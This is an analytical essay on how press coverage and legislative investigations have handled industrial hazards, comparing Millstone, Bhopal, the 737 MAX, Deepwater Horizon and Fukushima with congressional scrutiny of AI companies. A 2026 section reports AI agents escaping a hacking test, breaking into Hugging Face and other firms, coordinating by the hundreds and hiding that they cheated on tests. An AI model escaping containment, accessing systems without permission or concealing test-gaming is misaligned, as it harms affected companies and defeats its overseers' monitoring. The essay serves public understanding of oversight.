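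By then the NRC was already acting. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996), a January briefing to the agency's commissioners, describes a planned team inspection, extra staff for the site and a review of how the company treated employees who raised concerns. The NRC had also asked the company to explain under oath how it would comply with its licence. The same month, the agency put Millstone on its Watch List of troubled plants. Unit 1 had been shut since November for refuelling, and the company closed Unit 2 in February because of a suspected design fault.

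Pressure increased after the cover story. Unit 3 closed at the end of March, and the NRC then barred all three reactors from restarting without the commissioners' approval. It also ordered the company to hire outsiders to check its corrections and oversee its handling of employees' safety concerns. Collins's *Final Director's Decision Pursuant to 10 CFR 2.206*, the NRC's answer to a later petition, reports that Unit 3 restarted in July 1998 and Unit 2 in May 1999. Unit 1 never reopened. The company paid a $2.1 million penalty in 1997. In 1999 it pleaded guilty to 25 violations of federal law and agreed to pay $10 million, partly for false statements about the qualifications of trainee reactor operators.

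Congress asked its auditors to review the NRC after the *Time* cover, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) found that the NRC had let known problems persist at Millstone and two other plants because it trusted their backup systems and their managers' promises. Senior NRC officials had discussed Millstone's Unit 2 at nearly all of their twice-yearly meetings on troubled plants since 1991. In 1993 workers there tried about 30 times in 74 days to repair a leaking valve while the reactor kept running. The senior resident inspector recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled the inspector because they saw no legal basis for a shutdown.

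Time therefore did not detect the failure at Millstone or start the official response. Its cover story probably made it harder for the NRC to accept another set of promises, which was valuable because GAO criticized the NRC's habit of accepting them. No one can say how strictly the NRC would have treated the company without the story.

#### Was the danger real?

The NRC eventually concluded that the early fuel movements had "no actual safety consequences" because the pool never exceeded its temperature limit. It also decided not to penalize plants for routinely moving the full core, a practice it encouraged to reduce other risks during shutdowns. The violations were moving fuel too soon, cooling it without proper procedures and giving the NRC incomplete information. These were serious failures of discipline, but they probably did not bring the public close to a disaster.

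The complaint nevertheless led inspectors to a more dangerous fault 700 miles away. In *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant*, Lochbaum (2018) recounts that the NRC checked the company's other reactors, then required every plant owner to show under oath that its reactors matched their approved designs. The NRC also sent teams of engineers to inspect some of the reactors.

At the DC Cook plant in Michigan, one team found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two decades. If a small pipe broke, emergency pumps would cool the reactor with water from storage tanks, then switch to water collecting in a sump at the bottom of the building. But walls could trap that water, and the tanks might run dry before enough of it reached the sump, leaving the pumps with too little to keep the core from melting. Both reactors shut down in September 1997, and the owner fixed the flaw by drilling holes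 in the walls.

No reporter could plausibly have found this fault. But a complaint about one plant can expose a weakness in how a regulator checks all of them, and the regulator may find worse problems when it follows up. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the credit to the petition and the NRC's response, so the press deserves little of it, if any.

### Bhopal

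In Bhopal, in central India, the journalist Rajkumar Keswani identified the danger in advance. He took an interest in the local Union Carbide pesticide plant in 1981, after Mohammad Ashraf, a friend who worked there, warned of poor maintenance and a possible leak of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. Ashraf died that December after inhaling a different gas, phosgene, in an accident at the plant, according to Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rajkumar Keswani, Journalist Who Predicted Bhopal, Dies of Covid*.

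The Leaflet's *Rajkumar Keswani’s warning about a gas tragedy in Bhopal* describes how Keswani investigated for nine months and published three articles in 1982 in Rapat, a small Hindi weekly. One ran in September under the headline "Please Save This City", and in another he wrote that Bhopal was sitting on the edge of a volcano. According to an interview reposted in *bhopal gas tragedy look back* (2015), he also wrote to the state's chief minister and every member of its legislature, and petitioned the Supreme Court. His last warning appeared in June 1984 in Jansatta, a Hindi daily published in Delhi. On the night of 2 December that year, methyl isocyanate escaped from the plant and killed thousands of people.

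There was plenty of other evidence that the plant was unsafe. Another leak put 25 workers in hospital in January 1982, and their colleagues protested. That May, inspectors from Union Carbide's American headquarters found 61 safety and maintenance problems, 30 of them major, according to *Bhopal Lives*. Their report warned that equipment failure or poor maintenance could cause a leak, but the company kept it confidential, as Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide* notes.

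Udayavani's *Bhopal lawyer foresaw 1984 gas tragedy, sent notice to Union Carbide* reports that Shahnawaz Khan, a local lawyer, sent the company a legal notice, received a reply and was still collecting documents for a lawsuit when the gas escaped.

### Why did the two warnings fare so differently?

The most important difference was probably that Connecticut had a regulator that could act and other officials who could embarrass it when it did not. The NRC had inspectors at Millstone every day and could keep a closed reactor closed. According to an NRC estimate cited by GAO, a closure cost an owner $249,000 to $310,000 a day. At that rate, keeping one reactor closed for two years would cost about $180 million to $225 million, far more than any of the fines. Yet the NRC had used its powers timidly for years, and it acted only when its own inspector general, members of Congress and the press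 were all examining its conduct.

The New York Times reported in January 1985 that Bhopal's state government had 15 factory inspectors for more than 8,000 plants. The government also had little wish to confront the company. In December 1982 its labour minister had assured the legislature that the factory posed no danger and was too large an investment to move. Journalists could inform these officials of the hazard, but the officials had already decided to dismiss it.

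Documents also made Galatis's complaint easier to verify. The safety analysis specified how long workers had to wait before moving the fuel, and the plant's records showed when they had moved it. Investigators could establish a violation without deciding whether the pool might boil. Keswani was predicting a catastrophe, which officials could dismiss as alarmism. The company's confidential survey would have been much harder to dismiss.

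Time also reached senators and the NRC's leadership, whereas Rapat had a small local readership. National reach alone might not have prevented the Bhopal disaster, since Jansatta published Keswani's final warning almost six months before the leak. But one article is easier to ignore than sustained coverage, and Global Player's documentary series *Bhopal on the Brink of Disaster* describes the rest of the media as indifferent to Keswani's campaign.

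Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. People also remember Keswani because the disaster happened, while they forget most warnings that turn out to be wrong. An official who closed a factory after every alarming article would close many safe ones, so warnings need evidence that officials can check. This does not excuse the response in Bhopal, where injuries to workers and a man's death supported what Keswani wrote.

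### Does press coverage change how companies behave?

Three studies measure the effect of publicity across many workplaces, which avoids relying on a few famous stories.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examined nearby facilities of publicly listed companies after a local newspaper closed. The sample covered 33 daily newspaper closures in 45 counties, according to Good Jobs First, the research group that supplied the data on violations. Its database contained more than 310,000 civil and criminal cases since 2000, on matters including pollution, workplace safety, discrimination and fraud.

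Over the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The larger rise in penalties suggests that violations also became more serious. Heese's explanation, quoted by Talking Biz News, is that a company can pay a fine without damage to its reputation if the local media do not cover the fine.

The study counts only violations that officials caught. If newspapers also help officials catch violations, some misconduct would go unrecorded after a newspaper closed, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one. The study found that neither local economic conditions nor existing levels of fraud explained the result. But newspapers do not close at random, so some other change in those counties may have contributed.

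*Press and leaks* (Campa, 2018) examines toxic emissions from American plants between 1996 and 2009. Plants closer to a newspaper's headquarters were more likely to appear in that newspaper, and plants with more newspapers nearby emitted less. After newspapers covered their emissions, plants that made consumer goods cut those emissions by 29% compared with plants that received no coverage. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the coverage caused the cut.

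The link between nearby newspapers and lower emissions appeared only in consumer-goods industries, presumably because those companies fear losing customers. That pressure is probably weaker in much of heavy industry, since few people know which chemical plant supplied the ingredients of their paint, and households in the 1990s could rarely switch electricity companies. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* reports that only 4% of the 20 biggest polluters in each state received any coverage, an average of less than one plant per state. The companies also reported their own emissions, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from changes in reporting rather than lower emissions.

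*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) reports the largest effect. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, began sending local media and trade publications press releases about employers with large fines, generally at least $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would get a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* (Benevit) puts the number of inspections used at 150,000.

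After OSHA issued a press release about safety violations at one workplace, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. Employers seem to have responded because they feared how their own workers would react, and the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect.

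Johnson's result shows how far publicity can extend the effect of an inspection. OSHA's inspectors had already found the violations described in the press releases, so the result doesn't show that one investigative reporter is as effective as 210 inspectors.

### What can these studies show about disasters?

All three studies measure events common enough to count, but disasters are too rare to study with the same methods. An earlier draft of *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) covered 25,523 plants over 12 years, or at most about 306,000 plant-years. If a plant has a catastrophic accident once in 100,000 years on average, that sample would contain about three such accidents. Even if press coverage prevented 29% of them, the difference would be less than one accident, too small to distinguish from chance.

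The findings are still relevant if the same neglect causes both small violations and large accidents. A company that skips maintenance, for example, may have more minor leaks and a higher chance of a major one. Heese and colleagues offer the broadest evidence because they cover many kinds of misconduct, but most of those kinds, such as securities fraud and discrimination, have little to do with explosions. Campa measures routine pollution, which a plant can reduce without making its pressure vessels any safer.

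Johnson's finding about injuries seems more relevant, but it can also mislead. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had treated low rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were under control, a practice later criticized by an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker. Handrails and hard hats prevent injuries, but they do not stop a tower from overfilling with petrol. Publicity about injuries could even draw money away from preventing rarer dangers that nobody reports on.

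### Why do reporters miss hazards?

Reporters can measure some hazards from outside a plant. In 2005 the Houston Chronicle published its own air tests near refineries and chemical plants, which found high levels of several cancer-causing chemicals. A dormant fault emits nothing to measure, so reporters need insiders to learn about it, as they do with AI companies, and insiders often suffer badly for talking. *Nuclear Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that Paul Blanch, another Millstone whistleblower, was driven out of the industry and rehired by the company as a consultant only after the Time cover.

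The press is also slow to detect hazards because it depends on insiders. Employees usually try their managers first, then the regulator, and go to a journalist when neither has fixed the problem. That order is reasonable, because managers can fix a hazard faster than a journalist can publish a story about it. But reporters often learn of a hazard years after the organization does, and may not learn of it before it causes an accident.

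News organizations also prefer to cover dramatic dangers rather than common ones. In a 1979 study, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared causes of death with their coverage in two American newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. This bias may not help prevent disasters, because the drama comes only after they happen. Beforehand, there may be only a missing calculation or a postponed repair, which is difficult to explain and may never hurt anyone.

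The final obstacle is the cost of investigations. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton estimated the costs and benefits of several journalistic investigations. In 2008 the News & Observer in Raleigh, North Carolina, spent about $216,500 on a series about failures in the state's probation system. Hamilton estimated that the resulting reforms produced a net benefit of about $62 million in their first year, mainly by preventing murders, or $287 for every dollar the newspaper spent.

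The newspaper could collect almost none of that money, because people who never bought a copy were safer too and rival outlets could repeat its findings within hours. Hamilton chose investigations that led to measurable reforms, so the average investigation surely returns much less. Even so, the example shows why newspapers will do less of this work than would benefit the public.

The problem is worse for rare disasters. Suppose a $200,000 investigation persuades a company to halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The public gains an expected $500,000 a year, so the investigation pays for itself in less than five months. But the accident would probably not have happened in any reader's lifetime even without the investigation, so the editor can never prove that the money was well spent.

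Fewer newspapers can now afford such work. Heese and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures showing that the circulation of local newspapers in the United States fell by nearly half in two decades. Pew also found that newspapers' newsroom staff fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020. In October 2025, Northwestern University's journalism school reported that 136 newspapers had closed in the past year and that 213 counties had no local news source.

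Non-profit newsrooms such as ProPublica have taken on some long investigations, and national outlets still can. Both are good at pursuing a scandal once someone brings it to them, but they are less likely to have a reporter who has attended meetings about the same chemical plant for ten years and would notice if one of its engineers stopped coming.

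## Do legislative investigations of AI companies match those that follow industrial disasters?

Legislative investigations of AI companies do not yet match those that follow industrial disasters. Congress has questioned AI companies repeatedly since 2023, at an earlier stage than it questioned Boeing or BP. But no committee appears to have published a frontier AI developer's internal records or a detailed account of what went wrong inside one. The best disaster investigations published both, which reporters can rarely do without a leak.

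### How an investigation works

A congressional committee usually begins by sending a company questions and asking for documents. If the company refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, but Congress relies mainly on voluntary compliance, according to JD Supra's *Year in Preview*, a guide to recent investigations. Staff read the documents, interview the people who wrote them and prepare questions for a public hearing. The committee may then publish a report, and sometimes its members write a bill.

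Hearings are much more useful when legislators have read the documents first. A chief executive can answer a general question about safety with a general assurance, but will find that harder when a legislator asks about an engineer's email.

Subpoenas are slow to enforce. If someone refuses to comply, a committee can ask Congress to refer the case to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. The House or Senate can also authorize a lawsuit, but this has been uncommon, according to *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The firm adds that committees can use hearings and publicity to put more pressure on those who refuse.

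### The Boeing 737 MAX

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee began investigating the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the plane's second crash. The first crash had killed 189 people less than five months earlier. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and Boeing had told pilots almost nothing about the software.

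*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an 18-month investigation by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Staff sent 23 letters, 12 of them requesting records, and conducted two dozen formal interviews. They received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. The committee held five hearings and heard from numerous whistleblowers. The report's summary of these methods lists no subpoenas. Boeing had good reason to cooperate, because regulators had grounded its best-selling aircraft and the committee could have tried to compel it to do so.

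The records showed how much Boeing and the FAA had known. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in error, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists this test result among the information Boeing withheld from the FAA and its customers. The committee also obtained an analysis in which the FAA estimated, after the first crash, that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the FAA let the planes keep flying.

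Democratic staff wrote the 238-page final report, but both parties supported the law that followed in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, gives the FAA more control over the company employees who carry out checks on its behalf, and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

The law set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not approve new aircraft without a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. In December 2022 Congress exempted two MAX models that had missed the deadline, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The investigation had concentrated on how Boeing designed the MAX and how the FAA approved it, so it could not be expected to prevent every mistake in the factory.

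### Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Within eight weeks, Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak of the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, a 14-page letter about five decisions that they thought had made the well more dangerous. Three of them show how specific the letter was:

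- BP chose a well design with fewer barriers to escaping gas. The safer alternative would have cost $7 million to $10 million more.
- BP used six centralizers, devices that keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. Its contractor Halliburton had recommended 21.
- BP sent home a crew that could have tested the cement. The test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours.

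The letter also quoted a BP engineer's email about the centralizers: "who cares, it's done, end of story". It noted that the rig was 43 days behind schedule and cost about $500,000 a day to lease.

The hearing three days later was less informative. Hayward repeatedly said that he had not been involved in the decisions. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, apologized to BP for the $20 billion compensation fund the company had agreed to, which he called a White House "shakedown". Waxman did have evidence for one accusation. His staff had reviewed about 30,000 pages from BP and found no sign that Hayward had paid attention to the well's risks.

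The letter was also somewhat premature, and a committee that publishes quickly may have to correct its account later. A commission appointed by President Obama later agreed that many of BP's decisions had saved time while adding risk, but could not establish whether the missing centralizers had caused the blowout. The commission also blamed failures across the industry and in government, whereas the letter concentrated on BP.

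Congress never passed a comprehensive law on the safety of offshore drilling. The House passed a bill in July 2010, but the Senate did not. The Interior Department reorganized its drilling regulator and tightened the rules itself. In 2012 former members of the presidential commission gave Congress a D for its response.

### The Fukushima commission

After the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's cabinet set up an investigation known as ICANPS, and the parliament, the National Diet, later created an independent commission by law. None of the commission's ten members sat in parliament. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* lists a seismologist, a doctor, a chemist and a former chief prosecutor among them. In about six months, the commission interviewed 1,167 people and held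 nearly all its meetings in public. It could ask parliament to use its legal powers to obtain evidence.

The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, according to the summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*. In an English preface, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also attributed the disaster to Japanese habits such as obedience. Critics objected that blaming a whole culture let individuals avoid responsibility.

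Even with these powers, the commission depended on TEPCO for access to the plant. It wanted to enter one reactor building to check whether the earthquake had damaged equipment there before the tsunami arrived. A TEPCO official wrongly said the building was completely dark, and the commission cancelled the visit. An outside panel hired by TEPCO later concluded that the official had not misled the commission deliberately.

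Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in September 2012, but parliament had passed the necessary law in June, before the commission reported in July, so the report cannot have had much influence on the change. The commission also wanted parliament to monitor the new regulator permanently. The lower house created a committee for this in 2013, but Kurokawa complained for years that parliament was neglecting the commission's recommendations. According to the International House of Japan (2022), a separate private inquiry that looked back after ten years found the same weaknesses in crisis leadership during the COVID-19 pandemic.

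### Hearings on AI companies from 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first testified to Congress in May 2023, about six months after the company released ChatGPT. The senators were unusually friendly, and one asked whether Altman would be qualified to run a new AI regulator. They had no internal documents they could use to check his claims about safety. Altman proposed that the government license the most capable models. He later turned against the idea, and in June 2026 he told Congress to fund testing instead of requiring approval for models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

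In September 2024 the same Senate subcommittee received more specific information from former insiders. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said that for long periods hundreds of employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also testified. Their evidence resembled what whistleblowers gave the Boeing committee, but the subcommittee did not follow it with a comparable investigation.

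At a hearing in September 2025, parents told senators about teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. OpenAI had announced new protections for teenagers hours earlier, so the prospect of the hearing may have had some effect. Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, demanded documents from OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), published by his office, shows that he was already investigating Meta after press reports about its chatbots. Asking for documents after the parents had testified was reasonable, but it meant that senators could not use the companies' records at the hearing.

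### The investigations of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an outsider had broken into its systems (Representative Casar's office, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents were responsible. The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and were looking for its answers. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had broken into three other companies months earlier.

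Legislators reacted quickly. Ogles (2026), the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on July 31. On August 10, a group of 29 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, and 22 signed a letter to Anthropic. Greg Casar, who led the letter to OpenAI, also asked the Republican speaker of the House to have AI executives testify under oath. Stanciuc points out that members of the minority party cannot call hearings or issue subpoenas themselves.

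OpenAI replied a week after the deadline. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient because it relied on published reports and a conference presentation and omitted the logs the Democrats had requested. OpenAI had not said how often its models had gained unauthorized access to the internet, or whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had investigated the incident, but Casar objected that OpenAI had chosen them and given them only six days of supervised access.

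OpenAI may have had good reason not to publish the logs, since they could show other hackers how to repeat the attack, but that does not explain why a committee could not read them in confidence.

Senator Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI on September 9, asking 16 questions and demanding records by October 1. He called OpenAI reckless for continuing its tests after detecting problems (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI says that in late May a team saw an agent on the internet without permission but did not understand what this implied. According to CyberScoop, Hawley also accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its August report on the incident. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had investigated extensively and published its findings in detail (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties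 question OpenAI on breach*).

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, which Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had met members of Congress dozens of times in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Such meetings can inform legislators, but they leave no sworn public record.

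The hearing was still useful. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that about 1,200 agents had joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also describes senators asking informed questions about whether humans could still follow the models' reasoning. But Painter could describe only what OpenAI had let METR examine, and nobody from OpenAI was there to explain the company's decisions.

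Regulators and prosecutors then used the compulsory powers that the legislators had not used. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News, 2026). These investigations may obtain more than Congress has, but agencies often keep such records confidential, so the public might not learn much unless a case goes to court.

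### How do they compare?

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon | Fukushima | American AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two crashes that killed 346 people | An explosion that killed 11 people, and a huge oil spill | Reactor meltdowns | ChatGPT's release, insiders' warnings, harm to teenagers, AI agents hacking other companies |
| Power to compel | Subpoenas available, but the committee lists only requests | Subpoenas available | Could ask parliament to compel evidence | Subpoenas available to committees, but legislators relied on letters and invitations |
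| Internal records | About 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others | About 30,000 pages from BP by mid-June 2010 | Records and interviews from TEPCO and government | No comparable collection made public; OpenAI did not give Casar the logs |
| Expertise | Committee staff, outside engineers and official crash investigations | Committee staff and industry experts | Scientists and lawyers as members | Legislators' staff, academics and AI safety researchers |
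| Published findings | A 238-page report and interview transcripts | A detailed letter, with documents | A 641-page report | Letters and testimony |
| Resulting law | A 2020 law on aircraft certification | No comprehensive drilling safety law | A new regulator, under a law passed before the report | No federal law on frontier AI safety |

The comparison is a little unfair to Hawley because his investigation was less than three months old in early December. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) took about a year to publish its preliminary findings on Boeing. But Hawley will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and the investigation will probably continue only if a Democratic chair wants it to.

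### Do legislators understand the technology?

Congress has less technical help than it once had. Its Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, employed about 140 people and studied subjects from nuclear waste to computer security, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. GAO created a science and technology team in 2019, and fellowships place some technologists in congressional offices. Neither gives a committee its own engineers to examine an AI company's systems.

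But legislators can learn enough from outside experts to ask good questions. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether new technical features of its latest model would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The letter drew on public warnings from safety researchers, including some who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. The office also asked why the agents' nearly 20,000 posts on public websites had gone unnoticed.

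Once they had the records, staff who can handle 600,000 pages could read 70,000 messages, but they would need more help to work out why software agents wrote them. METR and Redwood used AI to help analyse the agents' behaviour and warned that they could not rule out errors.

The Boeing committee could also draw on official crash investigations, because American and foreign authorities have a legal right to examine wreckage and flight recorders. The United States has no equivalent body that automatically investigates serious AI incidents. A congressional committee must therefore work out the technical facts itself or rely on researchers whose access the company controls.

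Legislators can also learn about AI without producing evidence that others can use. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators with AI researchers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). This may have helped the senators, but a private briefing does not require companies to answer the researchers.

### The British Parliament

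The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined how Britain should govern AI from October 2022 to May 2024. No disaster had prompted the inquiry, and members of several parties agreed on its final report. The report raised concerns that some developers had not let the government's AI Safety Institute test models before release, despite an agreement at a summit in November 2023. It recommended that the next government name any company that had refused and publish the company's reasons.

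This was a useful way to check a voluntary promise, and American committees could copy it without a subpoena. But the British inquiry mainly took evidence on policy and did not examine internal company records. Its report also came at a bad time, two days before Parliament dissolved for an election. British committees can summon witnesses and papers too, but the Commons has not fined anyone for defying it since 1666, so they depend heavily on embarrassment to get people to comply.

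### Does Congress need a disaster?

Perhaps Congress has not investigated AI companies as thoroughly as Boeing because AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. The Boeing case gives this explanation some support, since the House committee opened its investigation only after a second crash. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it did not leave hundreds of bereaved families asking Congress for answers.

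The investigation of Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI models, shows that a legislative investigation can begin without a disaster. In November 2026, House Republicans considered a subpoena for its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. They wanted to know about sales that might have violated controls on exports to China. On December 1, Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours. Three days later, the committees published the 253-page transcript, in which he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

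The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) faults Huang for not recalling how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to a company called Megaspeed. A committee with the sales records would not need to rely on his memory. Still, Congress got a sworn interview within weeks, even though there had been no fatal accident.

Political priorities probably explain much of the difference. Many Republicans and Democrats share a suspicion of China but disagree about regulating AI safety. At the September hearing, Republicans such as Joni Ernst worried that restrictions would let China overtake the United States, which put Hawley at odds with much of his party. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers plan to investigate in 2027, and the most recent plans it lists are about Nvidia.

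AI incidents can also be easier to hide than disasters such as airliner crashes, because a company may be the only one that knows its model has broken into another firm. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that the public knows about the July incidents only because the developers disclosed them. This is slightly too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. It fits Anthropic's case better, because nobody had detected its models' intrusions when they happened. Freedman runs an organization that supports independent verification of AI companies, which is one of the ideas in the bills now before Congress.

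Waiting for a disaster is a poor way to decide when to investigate. In October 2018 Congress passed a law that encouraged the FAA to leave more safety checks to manufacturers. The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX came 24 days after the president signed it. A hearing that year on how Boeing employees were doing those checks might have attracted little attention, but it could have let the FAA's worried engineers speak while there was still time to change the plane.

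By that standard, the early AI hearings improve on the industrial pattern. Senators heard about weak security at OpenAI almost two years before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But Saunders was mainly describing the danger of people stealing models, not of models escaping, so acting on the testimony might not have prevented the attack. The senators also did not obtain the internal records they needed to judge how serious the weaknesses were or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

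## When does outside scrutiny make an organization defensive?

Outside scrutiny is most likely to make an organization defensive when it comes after a decision and from people whose views the organization thinks it already knows. Much of the scrutiny of hazardous industries is like this. Citizen groups often entered nuclear licensing cases after the utility and the regulator had settled the main questions, and Congress questioned BP's chief executive after the well had exploded.

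### Experiments on accountability

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgments to someone else. This sometimes improved their judgment, sometimes made no difference, and sometimes worsened their biases. People thought most self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to answer to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, was more interested in how they had decided than in the result, and had a legitimate reason to ask.

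Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the effect of timing on 325 people. The subjects gave opinions on capital punishment, a nuclear weapons freeze, university tuition and affirmative action quotas. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and either knew nothing about that person's politics or learned that the person was liberal or conservative. Some groups wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and the rest marked their position first.

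Scorers then rated the complexity of each person's reasoning from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and could not see why anyone disagreed scored 1. Someone who thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. The table gives the average scores.

| Whom the subject expected to answer to | Wrote thoughts before taking a position | Wrote thoughts after taking a position |
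|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face a person with unknown views raised the score by about half a point among people who had not yet taken a position, and lowered it by a quarter of a point among those who had. Taking a position narrowed people's thinking only if they expected to answer to someone.

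The subjects who took a position first already knew that they would have to defend it. Advance warning of scrutiny did not by itself make them self-critical, because they also needed a chance to think before committing themselves. Once a utility has poured the concrete for a plant, it may have little reason to doubt the design, even if it has known for years that a hearing is coming.

Subjects who knew their audience's politics had the easier option of agreeing. Among those who wrote down their thoughts first, people who expected a liberal audience gave more liberal opinions than people who expected no audience, and people who expected a conservative audience gave more conservative ones.

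### Do the results apply to organizations?

The experiment is only a rough guide to organizations. The subjects wrote for a few minutes about policies they did not control, and nobody could sue or dismiss them for a bad answer. The effects were also modest, since even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2 out of 7. In Beck's (2017) interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said there was a big gap between the laboratory and the world, where leaders answer to several audiences at once and try to influence all of them. He also said most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

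Studies set in business suggest that the problem does carry over. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with real advertising agency staff. Having to answer for their choices sometimes led them to emphasize the information their audience would accept over the most accurate information. A nuclear utility answers to investors as well as to its neighbours, so it may adjust its views to suit whichever group has more power over it.

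These findings predict that a group known to oppose nuclear power will get a defensive reply if it challenges a finished design. The group may still achieve something through a hearing without persuading the utility, as intervenors did in the core-cooling hearings. But defensive managers may stop looking for faults that the outsiders have not asked about.

### Selective disclosure

A company under pressure to be open can publish many figures and leave out the important ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou call this selective disclosure in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, their 2016 study of environmental reporting from 2004 to 2007 by 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries.

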